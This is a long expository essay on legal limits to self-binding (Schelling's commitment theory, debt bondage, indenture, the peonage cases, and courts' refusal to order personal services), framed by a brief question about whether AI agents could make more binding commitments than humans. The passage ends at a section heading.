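# Legal limits on binding oneself, and what they mean for human offers to AI agents

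## What makes an offer binding, and where the law sets limits

Self-binding means acting now to remove or penalise one's own later choices. People do it when they sign a contract, pledge a house against a loan, or write down how doctors should treat them in a future illness. The law in most countries supports much of this, within limits. People cannot sell themselves, and nobody may force them to work off a debt. Courts will not order them to perform personal services. They cannot sign away bankruptcy relief in advance, and they can revoke many of their instructions about future medical care. These limits protect the person who makes the promise, but they also put that person at a disadvantage, since a promise that no court will fully enforce is worth less to whoever receives it.

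### Why a promise needs something behind it

A cabinetmaker offers to fit out a shop over the coming months if the shopkeeper pays her in full today. He may hesitate even if he finds the price fair and her work excellent. Once she has the money, finishing the job will only use up her time and materials, so she will have a reason to walk away that she does not have now. Even if she is sincere today, he needs some reason to expect that she will still want to finish the job later, or will have to. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the person who made it worse off than keeping it.

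In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) noted that textbooks of his day listed the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a corporation that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, since it could give no one a reason to rely on its word. The right to be sued is therefore the power to make a promise. Schelling also described people who lack that power. A contractor with no assets to pay damages, in a country that does not imprison debtors, may lose a job that both he and the customer wanted him to have. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but the prisoner stays captive because neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

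Schelling's better-known claim is the paradox that, in haggling, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay 19,000 than lose the house. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000, a price of 19,000 would cost him 24,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then only accept 16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer has gained by giving up his option to pay more.

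As Schelling pointed out, the seller can get around the device by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. The device also works only where courts enforce bets, so who can commit, and how firmly, depends partly on legal institutions. To show what happens when people differ in their ability to commit, Schelling imagined a society in which some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, and everyone knows who the members are. A member who names a price with those words has made a final offer, while an outsider who names a price is only bargaining. But if two members commit at the same moment to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

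The house buyer binds himself against the seller, so the seller must not be able to release him. The cabinetmaker's promise is for the shopkeeper's benefit, and he can release her whenever he likes. Most legal limits on self-binding apply to promises like hers.

How well this theory describes real negotiation is open to dispute. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, but his experience is not a test of the theory. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his reliance on microeconomics and on an American Cold War outlook led him to misdescribe his own main examples, Cuba and Vietnam. The criticism seems serious if the theory is used to explain how governments behave in a crisis. It has less force for an ordinary contract, where a court supplies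 the penalty and neither party has to guess at the other's resolve.

### The arithmetic of a credible promise

A promise is credible when the promisor would lose at least as much by breaking it as she would gain.

The loss consists mainly of the money a court can take from her and the future business she would lose. The loss of business can deter her even where there are no courts. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, analysed agreements in which the only remedy for a violation is to stop dealing with the violator. Each party then weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it would lose if discovered. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that to deter a firm from cheating, its prices must be far enough above the costs it could recover by quitting that the later profits it would lose are worth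 more than the gain from cheating. If each of the cabinetmaker's future jobs would bring her 500 dollars more than her next-best use of the time, and a scandal would lose her ten of them, her reputation is worth 5,000 dollars to her, ignoring interest.

The legal part of the loss has a ceiling. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled people who cause accidents and cannot pay for the harm. Someone with assets of 30,000 dollars will treat a liability of 100,000 exactly as he would treat one of 30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Firms meet the same ceiling: an electric utility with a hundred million dollars in assets may build a plant that could cause losses in the billions. Shavell wrote about accidents and not about promises, but the reasoning carries over, since a judgment for breach of contract is also worth no more than the defendant can pay. Putting the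 pieces together, with D for the damages a court would award, A for the assets that creditors can reach and R for the value of reputation, the promise is credible when

min(D, A) + R ≥ G.

Suppose that creditors can reach 20,000 dollars of the cabinetmaker's property, that her reputation is worth 5,000, and that the damages would exceed her assets. The most she can lose is 25,000 dollars. If breaking her promise to the shopkeeper would save her 25,000 in materials and in other work she could take on, the promise just meets the condition, though a cautious shopkeeper would want some margin because she would be equally well off breaking it. If breaking it would save her 60,000, she falls short by 35,000, however honest she is. Collateral, which is property that a creditor may take if a promise is broken, makes the 20,000 easier to collect but increases it only if the collateral includes something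 that creditors could not otherwise reach.

These figures assume that courts enforce contracts more reliably than they do. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, notes that parties spend substantial resources on legal enforcement and that judges often lack the information to assess what the parties did. If the cabinetmaker thinks a lawsuit has an even chance of success, the 20,000 dollars are worth only 10,000 to her, and her ceiling drops from 25,000 to 15,000.

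A legal limit on enforcement also lowers the ceiling. If the law shields 8,000 dollars' worth of her tools and household goods from creditors, she can lose only 17,000. Future earnings matter more. If she could make a pledge of 35,000 dollars in later wages that no one could cancel, she could lose 60,000, and the larger job would become possible. But if bankruptcy can wipe out the debt before she earns those wages, the shopkeeper cannot count on them.

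A court order to do the work would take away what she gains by leaving, rather than add to what she loses, because she could not keep the time she had hoped to save. This kind of enforcement could secure a promise even from someone with no property, which is one reason employers and creditors dealing with poor people have historically wanted it.

The inequality also leaves out misjudgment and conscience. The promisor acts on their own estimate of the loss, which the other side can badly misjudge. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells the story of John Marshal, who gave King Stephen of England his second son as a hostage to secure a promise to surrender, then prepared for a siege instead. When the king threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and the means to make more. Conscience can make a promise more reliable than the inequality implies, since many people keep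 promises they could profitably break, but a stranger cannot easily observe it.

Parties can sometimes overcome a shortfall by dividing the exchange into stages. Schelling considered two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep his own money. If they split the gift into many small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. The cabinetmaker could likewise divide the 60,000-dollar job into three stages that each cost her 20,000 to complete, with payment at the start of each stage. Her temptation to walk away would then never exceed 20,000 dollars, which is below her ceiling of 25,000. This helps only when the exchange can be divided into useful pieces, so it is not an option for a lender who must hand over the whole purchase price of a house on one day.

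### Three ways of protecting a right

Limits on self-binding belong to a larger family of legal rules. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) gave the standard classification of these rules in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, starting from what they call entitlements. When two people's interests conflict, as when one neighbour wants to make noise and the other wants silence, the law must decide whose interest prevails. That person holds the entitlement, and the law must then decide how to protect it.

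A property rule requires anyone who wants an entitlement to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule lets others take or destroy the entitlement without consent if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. A rule of inalienability forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. One thing can fall under all three rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a neighbour who wants a man's house must pay the price he asks, the government may take it for compensation, and no one can validly buy it from him while he is drunk or incompetent.

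The classification fits promises quite well. If the only remedy for a broken promise is money, a liability rule protects the shopkeeper, so the cabinetmaker may leave the job and pay the amount a court sets. If the court would order her to finish, his protection is closer to a property rule, and she would have to buy her release at a price he accepts. Her right not to become anyone's slave is inalienable, meaning she cannot give it up or transfer it even by free consent.

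Lawyers also distinguish default rules from mandatory rules. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, if a buyer and seller don't settle where the goods should be delivered, the law supplies a place. A mandatory rule applies whatever the parties agree. The distinction matters here because a default limit on enforcement is only a small obstacle to a promisor who needs to be believed, since she can waive it. She cannot waive a mandatory limit, even if she would pay to do so.

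Calabresi and Melamed offer several reasons why a legal system might refuse a transfer that both sides want. A sale may injure third parties who are too numerous to bargain over it. Some of those injuries have no acceptable price, such as the distress of people who have to live among slaves. Lawmakers may judge that a person is in no position to choose well, which is paternalism in the ordinary sense. Or people may want the restriction for themselves, as Ulysses wanted to be tied to the mast, so that a passing temptation cannot undo what they prefer in the long run. This last reason can justify a ban on rash promises, but it can equally justify letting people make promises they cannot later escape. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that whatever the official reason for a ban, some group gains from it and another loses. Later scholars have contested part of their framework, but the dispute that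 *Optional Law in Property* describes is about whether property rules or liability rules are more efficient, not about inalienability.

Schelling gives one more reason in a footnote. A secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which makes it harder for him to sell his vote but also protects him from threats. Similarly, people have little reason to extort a promise from someone who cannot make it.

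### What each of the four limits blocks

Because the law bans selling oneself, a contract of slavery is void from the start. The law also does not uphold peonage (compelled labour to pay off a debt) or the old form of indenture, in which a person contracted to serve a master for a fixed term and courts enforced the contract by arrest or forced return.

Under the rule on personal services, a court will not grant specific performance, which is an order to do the promised work. A singer who walks out on a theatre owes it money, and a court may issue a negative injunction that forbids her to sing for a rival during the contract term, but it will not order her to go on stage.

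Bankruptcy law keeps people from being legally bound to most debts for life. A debt is valid, and creditors can collect on it, until the discharge, which releases the bankrupt person from legal liability for most earlier debts. A borrower's advance agreement never to seek a discharge is unenforceable.

An advance directive is a set of instructions about later medical care that a person gives while competent. Because the person can revoke it, it cannot be enforced against them if they change their mind. Some patients want a directive that binds them even if they object during a later illness, known as a self-binding directive or "Ulysses contract", but the law allows this only to a limited extent.

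The first three limits can be explained by weighing gains against losses. The medical limit is hard to explain this way, because it involves no creditor and no money. The parties are, in effect, the same person at two different times, and a doctor has to decide whether to follow that person's earlier or later wishes.

### The question about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, negotiating or delegating, for a person, a firm or itself. Legislators and judges designed the four limits for human beings, and it is not obvious that any of them would stop such an agent, or the firm that runs it, from committing itself more completely than a person can. If none does, people who bargain with AI agents may be like the outsiders in Schelling's imagined society, who could make offers but not final ones. But the limits may matter little, because modest assets and the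 difficulty of proving a breach might prevent most people from making final offers even without them.

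## Bans on selling oneself and on labour forced by debt

The cabinetmaker can pledge tools and has customers to lose. Someone with neither can offer only future work, and that offer is worth little unless the other side can hold them to it. Creditors have held workers to such offers in two main ways, both of which put the worker in another person's power. Under debt bondage, a borrower serves the lender until the debt is gone, and the lender often decides how much each month's work is worth. Under indenture, the parties fix the length of service at the start, and the debt ends with the term.

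### Debt bondage in Athens and Rome

In early Athens, a poor farmer could pledge his own body as security for a loan. If he failed to repay, the lender could keep him in bondage or sell him abroad. Solon, who held office around 594 BC, cancelled outstanding debts and banned loans secured on the borrower's person. The ban applied even to Athenians who were willing to pledge themselves.

Early Rome had a similar contract called *nexum*, which put a debtor in the lender's power until he had repaid the loan or worked it off. Livy, writing about three centuries later, said that a law ended it in 326 BC because a lender had abused a young man held in bondage for his father's debt. The new law let lenders claim a debtor's goods but not his body. The story may well be embellished. Roman creditors could still seize debtors after a court judgment, so the reform went less far than Livy implies.

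Neither city abolished slavery, and under Roman law a free adult could still become a slave through his own act in at least one way. Ellerman's *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* quotes a rule from the emperor Justinian's sixth-century codification that made a free person over twenty a slave if he let someone sell him so that he could share the price. Ellerman treats this as slavery by contract, but it may be closer to a penalty for a swindle in which a free man posed as a slave, took part of the money and then claimed his freedom. If so, the rule is poor evidence that Roman law allowed people to sell themselves to raise money.

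English law later distinguished slavery from long service. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whom Ellerman also quotes, thought a contract of outright slavery was impossible. But he saw nothing wrong with a master having a right to someone's service for life, which he compared to an apprentice's seven-year term. Courts that held this view could readily enforce a contract for four or five years of service.

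### How indenture paid for a passage

In the seventeenth century a passage from England to Virginia cost around six pounds, and few young farm workers had that much. A lender in London had little reason to advance the money, because the borrower would soon be an ocean away, with no property to seize and no neighbours who knew him. The good prospects that made the trip worthwhile also made it tempting to disappear on arrival.

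Indenture got round this by making the migrant's labour the repayment. In an English port he signed a contract with a merchant or ship's captain, promising to serve for a fixed number of years in return for the passage, food, clothing and lodging. On arrival the captain sold the contract to a planter, who then owned the right to the migrant's remaining years of work. The migrant received little or no wage during the term, but at the end he was free and usually received clothing, tools, corn or money, known as freedom dues.

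Suppose the captain wants ten pounds for the contract, to cover the passage, the risk that servants die at sea and his own profit. If a servant's work is worth three pounds a year to the planter beyond the cost of keeping him, the planter needs three years and four months to recover the price, ignoring interest. A four-year term leaves the planter a small margin. A stronger or more skilled servant whose work brings in five pounds a year would repay the price in two years. The parties therefore adjusted the length of the term, where parties to other contracts would adjust an interest rate or a wage.

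Actual contracts fit this logic fairly well. In *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984), the economic historian David Galenson traced the system to Virginia by 1620. Terms of four to seven years became common. Galenson also found that in eighteenth-century London contracts, older, literate and skilled servants got shorter terms, and so did those who agreed to go to the West Indies, where conditions were worse. Migrants with more to offer seem to have bargained for better terms, at least when they signed before sailing. But kidnappers and dishonest recruiters also supplied the trade, so a properly drawn-up contract does not prove that the servant chose freely.

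The arrangement depended on forcing runaway servants to return, since they had no money to pay damages. Colonial authorities arrested runaways, returned them to their masters and lengthened their terms. Virginia at one time added two days for each day of absence, and Maryland ten. Servants who expected this had much less to gain by leaving, so planters could buy their contracts with some confidence. But brutal masters could use the same power, and a planter could sell a servant's contract without the servant's consent.

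European indenture to the United States had largely faded by the 1830s, as fares fell relative to incomes and more migrants travelled on savings or money from relatives. American judges and legislators closed off indenture, but by then many migrants no longer needed it to pay for the voyage. A related system carried Asian workers to Caribbean plantations until 1917.

### The Case of Mary Clark

Mary Clark was born into slavery around 1801, possibly in Kentucky. Lighty (2008), in *The Case of Mary Clark*, recounts that Benjamin Harrison bought her in Kentucky in 1814, took her to the Indiana Territory and obtained a thirty-year indenture from her. The territory had repealed the law permitting such indentures in 1810, but some residents kept making them. Indiana's new state constitution then banned slavery and involuntary servitude. In October 1816, four months after its adoption, Harrison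 cancelled the indenture. General Washington Johnston, a lawmaker whose first name was "General", paid Harrison 350 dollars, and Clark signed a new contract to serve Johnston as a housemaid for twenty years.

The man who had been holding her received the price, which comes to 17.50 dollars for each year of her work. According to the contract, she had signed of her own free will. Johnston had reason to doubt such wording, because in 1808 he had presented a report to the territorial legislature with the complaint that masters commonly forced Black people to bind themselves for terms as long as their lives. Such wording was common. In an 1815 indenture from the neighbouring Illinois Territory, reproduced by the New-York Historical Society, a woman of about twenty named Lucy "voluntarily" bound herself as an apprentice for forty years.

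In April 1821, Clark's lawyer, Amory Kinney, asked the local court to release her, but it sent her back to Johnston to serve out her time. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed that decision in November in *Case of Clark*. Judge Holman accepted that she had consented in 1816, though he could have questioned it. He also set her colour aside and treated the indenture as an ordinary contract for personal service, so his reasoning applied to everyone.

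Holman began from the general rule that courts did not force people to perform contracts. The exceptions mostly concerned land. He thought it would be bad policy to force people to perform service contracts, even if courts enforced every other contract this way. Anyone who loses a lawsuit resents having to do what they had refused to do, but most can perform quickly or at a distance. A servant would have to work under the supervision of the person she had just fought in court and obey that person's orders, perhaps for years. Holman considered this as degrading as slavery and likely to cause even more bitterness in a country that professed equality.

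Johnston argued that he was asking the court only to refuse to help Clark leave, not to make her work. Holman replied that this was worse, because judges who would not compel service after hearing both sides could hardly let a master compel it himself under "the law of the strong".

Holman said the law could presume that Clark served willingly as long as she served without complaint. Her request for release showed that she no longer did, and her earlier signature could not make her service voluntary now. On this reasoning, consent to serve has to last as long as the service. An indenture can record what the servant intends, and perhaps support a claim for damages, but it cannot give the master the assurance he pays for, that she will stay even if she changes her mind.

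Holman treated apprentices as a different case because they were minors under authority derived from their parents. Of soldiers and sailors, he said only that their case depended on national policy. The ruling freed Clark, who went back to Vincennes, raised a family with her husband Samuel and died in 1840. It did not free everyone in her position. Lighty notes that the federal census of 1830 counted three slaves in Indiana, while a nineteenth-century local historian reported that another count that year found 32 in Vincennes alone.

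### The Thirteenth Amendment and the Peonage Act

The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1865, bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. It binds private people as well as governments. Ellerman notes that in the decade before the Civil War, at least six states had passed laws allowing free Black people to choose a master and become slaves voluntarily, and that Louisiana's 1859 law made the choice binding for life. The Amendment ended those schemes too, but its wording left room to argue that someone who had agreed to serve was not serving involuntarily.

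Congress closed that gap for debt in the Peonage Act of 1867. Its immediate target was New Mexico, where poor workers served their creditors under a system inherited from Spanish and Mexican rule, but it applied to every state and territory. The Act voided any law or custom that held people to "voluntary or involuntary" service as peons to pay off a debt. It also made it a crime to hold anyone in peonage, arrest them for that purpose or return them to it. The penalty was a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, one to five years in prison, or both.

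In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the phrase "voluntary service" does not ban all work for a creditor. Compulsion is what makes someone a peon. Some peons had agreed to enter the creditor's service and others had not, but this difference concerned only how the servitude began. Debtors who work to pay off a debt are not peons if they may leave at any time, even if leaving exposes them to a claim for damages.

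Samuel Clyatt had travelled from Georgia to Florida and had two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, arrested on warrants for larceny. The Court saw the warrants as an excuse for taking the men back to Georgia to work out a debt. It upheld the Act and read it broadly, but it set aside Clyatt's conviction and four-year sentence and ordered a new trial, because the indictment charged him with *returning* the men to peonage and no evidence showed that they had been peons before. Justice Harlan, who thought the case was full of barbarities, objected that the jury had heard enough evidence.

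### Bailey v. Alabama

After 1867, few employers could openly claim a right to hold a debtor, but several southern states let them achieve the same result through fraud law. The leading case on the practice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alonzo Bailey v. State of Alabama* (1911).

On 26 December 1907 Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for a year as a farmhand for the Riverside Company in Montgomery County. The company advanced him 15 dollars. His wage was 12 dollars a month, of which he would receive 10.75 and the company would keep 1.25 towards the advance. At that rate he would finish repaying it only at the end of the year. Bailey worked through January and three or four days of February, then left. He had worked off little more than a dollar of the advance and did not repay the rest.

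Alabama had long punished workers who took an advance while intending to cheat the employer. Prosecutors found that intention hard to prove, so in 1903 the legislature made it prima facie evidence of fraud if a worker left without just cause and did not refund the money. This was enough to convict him unless other evidence contradicted it. A separate Alabama rule barred the accused from testifying about motives he had not told anyone, so Bailey could not say in court that he had meant to stay.

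The company's manager was the only witness. The jury found Bailey guilty, and the judge fined him 30 dollars and costs. If he could not pay, he faced 136 days of hard labour over a debt of about five weeks' wages.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, first considered the statute's practical effect. Prosecutors could already convict workers when the circumstances suggested fraud, so they needed the new presumption only when nothing did. Without evidence of fraud, a worker who left and kept the money had only broken a contract and failed to pay a debt. A statute that let a jury convict on those facts was, in effect, a law against quitting while in debt. Hughes noted that a worker who stayed until he had cleared the debt faced no punishment, which would be surprising if the state's real concern were fraud at the time of signing.

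He then concluded that a state could not have such a law. It could not let the company seize Bailey and hold him until he had worked off 15 dollars, or send constables to do so. The majority thought a threat of prison could force him to work as effectively as a guard could, perhaps more so. Although Bailey had agreed to do the work, the servitude would be "not less involuntary because of the original agreement". If he broke the contract, he was liable only for the company's loss. And since Alabama could not make quitting a crime directly, it could not do so through a presumption.

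Justice Holmes's dissent, which Justice Lurton joined, contains one of the clearest judicial defences of letting workers bind themselves. Holmes argued that states could make breach of contract a crime and punish it with fines and prison. That threat might well keep a worker in a job he wanted to leave, but Holmes did not count it against a law "that it is effective". He thought the state should prohibit contracts that ought not to be made, but if a contract was fair, he saw no reason why the state should not "throw its weight on the side of performance". He also trusted juries to distinguish a cheat from a man who had changed his mind.

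Employers may well advance more money when the law backs a contract as firmly as Holmes wanted, but the law can do more than either prohibit a contract or enforce it with prison. Under the majority's ruling, the agreement stays valid and the worker can be sued for breaking it, but nobody can force him to do the work. Bailey's trial also gives reason to doubt Holmes's trust in juries, since the prosecution's only evidence that Bailey intended to cheat was that he had left and not repaid the debt. Hughes called the law an instrument of compulsion "peculiarly effective as against the poor and the ignorant".

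The Court declined to consider Bailey's race because the statute, on its face, applied to everyone. The ruling is therefore general, but it leaves out much of the law's purpose. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* explains that southern states used vagrancy laws and other devices to force poor Black people to work, and that the decision had no immediate effect on other states' peonage laws.

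### What counts as compulsion

Alabama also allowed a person who could not pay a criminal fine to have a farmer pay it as surety, in return for a promise to work for the farmer until he had earned the money back. If the worker quit, he committed a new crime. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), Ed Rivers owed a $15 fine for petty theft and $43.75 in costs. A farmer named Reynolds paid, and Rivers agreed to work for him for nine months and twenty-four days at $6 a month. Rivers stopped after about a month. Reynolds had him arrested, and a court fined him one cent plus $87.05 in new costs. A second farmer, Broughton, paid that sum in return for fourteen and a half months of work, so Rivers now owed more labour than he had at the start.

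At the rates in Alabama's code, Rivers could have worked off the original fine and costs in about 68 days of hard labour for the county. He had instead promised nearly ten months to Reynolds, a private farmer, perhaps because county labour was so much worse. The state's lawyers defended the system as humane and said the convict was practically a free man. The Court ruled that this was peonage, because Rivers was working off a debt to Reynolds under constant fear of another arrest. The exception for punishing crime did not apply, because Alabama had accepted Reynolds's money in place of the sentence.

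Florida's legislature passed a fraud statute much like Alabama's in 1907, dropped the presumption after *Bailey*, restored it in 1919 and re-enacted the law in 1941 and 1943. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the whole statute in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Pollock, a labourer, had taken a five-dollar advance and had not worked it off. He had no lawyer and pleaded guilty, believing that anyone who quit while owing an employer money was guilty. The judge fined him 100 dollars and, when he could not pay, sent him to jail for sixty days. Florida argued that the presumption had played no part because he had pleaded guilty. The Court replied that a person might plead guilty because the presumption made a defence look hopeless.

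Justice Jackson's opinion in *Pollock* also gives a reason for the ban that doesn't depend on doubting the worker's judgment when he signs. A worker's usual defence against bad pay or bad treatment is to go elsewhere. If he can't leave, he has no way to improve his conditions and the employer has little reason to improve them. A contract that looks fair on the first day can therefore become worse for him later. This partly answers Holmes, who judged the contract by its terms and paid less attention to how an employer might behave once the worker could not leave.

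These cases involved arrest, jail or the threat of them. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered subtler pressure. Two men with intellectual disabilities had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for seventeen hours a day, at first for 15 dollars a week and later for nothing. The Kozminski family, who ran the farm, fed and housed them badly, cut them off from relatives and neighbours, abused them and brought them back when they left. A family member also threatened to have one of the men put in an institution. Prosecutors argued that the combined effect of this treatment was to make the men psychological hostages.

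The Court held that involuntary servitude, as a crime under the two statutes at issue, requires physical force, legal coercion or a threat of either. Justice O'Connor feared that a test based on whether the victim felt able to refuse would criminalize a great deal of everyday pressure, and that people couldn't tell in advance what was illegal. A victim's vulnerability still mattered, because a threat that would not move most people might compel someone with a disability. There was enough evidence of force and legal threats to permit a conviction, but the Court ordered a new trial because the jury might have relied on other kinds of pressure.

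In 2000 Congress created a separate, broader offence of forced labour. It covers threats of serious harm, and a later amendment made clear that this includes psychological, financial and reputational harm. An employer can therefore commit the crime without touching a worker, for instance by using a ruinous debt to frighten them into staying. The narrower definition of involuntary servitude in *Kozminski* still applies to the statutes interpreted in that case.

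### The international conventions

Most countries have also accepted treaties against slavery. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of an owner. The definition does not depend on consent, so a person who agreed to that condition would still be a slave. The convention required governments to abolish slavery progressively and as soon as possible, rather than immediately.

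The Forced Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted in 1930, does consider consent. It defines forced labour as work that someone exacts under threat of a penalty and for which the worker has not volunteered. This raises Mary Clark's problem again, since a servant may volunteer one year and want to leave the next. The ILO's supervisory committee, much like Judge Holman, has held that a worker who initially agreed to the work keeps the right to leave after reasonable notice. The convention exempts compulsory military service, ordinary civic duties, some prison labour, work in emergencies and minor communal work.

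Under the United Nations' supplementary slavery convention of 1956, a debtor is in debt bondage if he pledges his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security for a debt, and either the reasonable value of the work is not credited against the debt or the length and nature of the work have no limit. An indenture with a fixed term and fair credit for each month's labour might fall outside this definition. The American Peonage Act is stricter, because it applies whenever the debtor is not free to stop, however honestly the creditor keeps his accounts. A government that jailed the servant for leaving could also breach the 1930 convention, at least as the ILO's committee reads it.

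### What a person may still promise

The bans do not cover ordinary employment contracts. An American may promise to work for a year, accept money in advance and repay it out of wages. If she leaves early, she owes damages and the unearned part of the advance, and the employer can sue her for both. But nobody may arrest her, hold her or threaten her with prison to keep her at work. It is disputed whether the Thirteenth Amendment also prevents a civil court from ordering her to do the work. Oman argues in *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment* that it does not always do so.

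The right to claim damages gives an employer little protection when the worker is as poor as Bailey. He owed the Riverside Company nearly 14 dollars when he left, and a farmhand earning 10.75 dollars a month probably had little that a court could seize. The company could protect itself by lending him less at a time, just as the shopkeeper can pay the cabinetmaker in stages, but that would not help a worker who needed the full 15 dollars in December.

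States may still punish fraud. Someone who takes an advance with no intention of working for it can go to prison, but only if the prosecution proves that intention with evidence other than the unpaid debt and the worker's departure. States may also make convicted prisoners work, although under *Reynolds* a private creditor may not take over the sentence.

For a long time sailors were an exception. In 1895 four seamen who had signed on in San Francisco left the *Arago* mid-voyage at Astoria, Oregon. The authorities jailed them until the ship was ready to sail, then put them back on board against their will. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897). It reasoned that the law had treated sailors' contracts as special since ancient times, that desertion could endanger a ship, and that the Thirteenth Amendment was not meant to change such customs. It also suggested that servitude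 could not be involuntary if someone had entered it knowingly, which is hard to reconcile with the court's later opinions in *Clyatt* and *Bailey*. Justice Harlan dissented. Congress largely settled the matter with the Seamen's Act of 1915, which ended imprisonment for desertion from merchant ships.

The armed forces remain an exception. A volunteer who enlists in the United States normally takes on eight years of military obligation, part of it usually in the reserves, and one who walks away can face a court martial and prison. In *In re Grimley* (1890), the Supreme Court compared enlistment to marriage because it begins as a contract but changes a person's legal status. A recruit who regrets enlisting therefore cannot get out by paying damages. This means an eighteen-year-old with no property can make the government a promise of several years' work that is enforceable by prison. No private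 employer could lawfully accept such a promise. The ILO's committee says that people who volunteered for a military career should be able to resign in peacetime within a reasonable period.

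## Why courts do not order people to work

The bans on slavery and peonage explain why a private employer cannot have a worker arrested for leaving. It is less obvious why courts also refuse to order a well-paid singer to finish a three-month engagement.

### The rule in four countries

In the United States, judges made this rule. Section 367 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, gives the standard wording: "A promise to render personal service will not be specifically enforced." Personal service is work that the promisor has to do in person, such as singing, teaching or running a company. The rule is mandatory, so it applies even if the worker agreed in the contract to a court order.

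In Great Britain, section 236 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 forbids any court to compel an employee to work, or to attend a place in order to work. A court may not do so indirectly either, by prohibiting the employee from breaking the contract. The section does not cover self-employed performers, but an older judge-made rule gives them much the same protection.

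Civil-law countries such as France and Germany exempt personal services from orders to perform a contract, as common-law countries do. Dagan and Heller's *Specific Performance* explains that civil-law countries treat an order to perform as the normal remedy for breach, while common-law courts treat it as an exception. The French Civil Code generally lets a creditor insist on performance, but French courts do not force anyone to do work that depends on them personally. When James Whistler refused to hand over a portrait of Lady Eden that her husband had commissioned, the courts let him keep the picture and made him return the price and pay damages. An employee in France who leaves a fixed-term job early without a permitted reason also owes money.

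A German court can give judgment that an employee must work, but the employer cannot have it enforced. German courts usually enforce judgments of this kind with fines or detention, but section 888 of the Code of Civil Procedure rules out both for services under a service contract.

The common-law rule is older than the Thirteenth Amendment. Krawiec and Oman (2025), in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*, trace it to English judges of the early nineteenth century, who doubted that they could supervise the work. In *Clarke v. Price* (1819), the court refused to order a law reporter to write the reports he had promised a publisher. They write that courts began to explain the rule in terms of servitude only later in the century. The 1821 ruling that freed Mary Clark is an early exception, since Judge Holman compared forced service to slavery.

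### Why damages often fall short

The disappointed party can claim damages, which are meant to put them where they would have been if the worker had kept the promise. But they must prove the loss with reasonable certainty, and both sides must have been able to foresee it. These requirements are hard to meet when the whole value of the contract lies in one person's talent or fame.

In March 1926 the Chicago Coliseum Club arranged for Jack Dempsey, the heavyweight boxing champion, to fight in September. Dempsey pulled out and told the club it had no contract. The club claimed that the fight would have made a profit of 1.6 million dollars. An Illinois court refused to award any of this because the profit depended on the weather, publicity and rival attractions, among other things. The club recovered only some minor expenses.

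The parties can try to avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on the sum owed for a breach. But if a judge finds the sum out of proportion to the likely loss, the court will refuse to enforce it as a penalty. Even a party who wins damages may struggle to collect them, because a defendant may hide assets and federal law shields most of a debtor's wages from creditors.

Low damages leave part of the loss with the employer and can also lead employees to leave when they gain less than the employer loses. Suppose that a coach's departure would cost his university 300,000 dollars, and that a rival's offer is worth 500,000 dollars more to him than his present job. If the court awards the full 300,000, he can pay it and still be 200,000 better off by moving. If the university can prove only 100,000, it bears the other 200,000. He would then also leave for an offer worth just 150,000 more, even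 though the university would lose twice that amount before damages.

### *Lumley v. Wagner*

In November 1851 Johanna Wagner, a star of the Berlin opera, agreed to sing for Benjamin Lumley at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, which he ran, twice a week for three months from April 1852, at £400 a month. In a clause added later, she promised not to sing at any other theatre or concert without Lumley's written permission. Frederick Gye, who ran the rival opera house at Covent Garden, then offered her more money, and she agreed to sing for him instead.

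Lumley asked the Court of Chancery to stop Wagner from singing elsewhere. Her lawyers argued that her promise not to do so was part of the same bargain as her promise to sing for Lumley. They said that if the court could not enforce her promise to sing, it should not enforce the other, since that would only be a roundabout way of making her sing for him. *Kemble v. Kean* (1829) gave them some support, because the judge in that case had refused to stop an actor from performing at a rival theatre.

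Lord St Leonards, the Lord Chancellor, rejected the argument. He accepted that he could not make Wagner sing. But she had promised not to sing elsewhere, and she could not complain if he were to hold her to that promise and "thus possibly cause her to fulfil her engagement".

A negative injunction of this kind reduces what the promisor gains by leaving, because she can no longer collect the rival's fee. Wagner could still refuse to sing for Lumley, but she would then spend three months off the stage.

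Wagner chose to stay off the stage, so Lumley never got his season from her, and his theatre closed after the summer. She sang for him at the theatre in 1856, long after the injunction had ceased to matter. Lumley also sued Gye for luring her away. The judges accepted in 1853 that a person could be liable for this, but a jury later found in Gye's favour.

### When an injunction becomes an order to work

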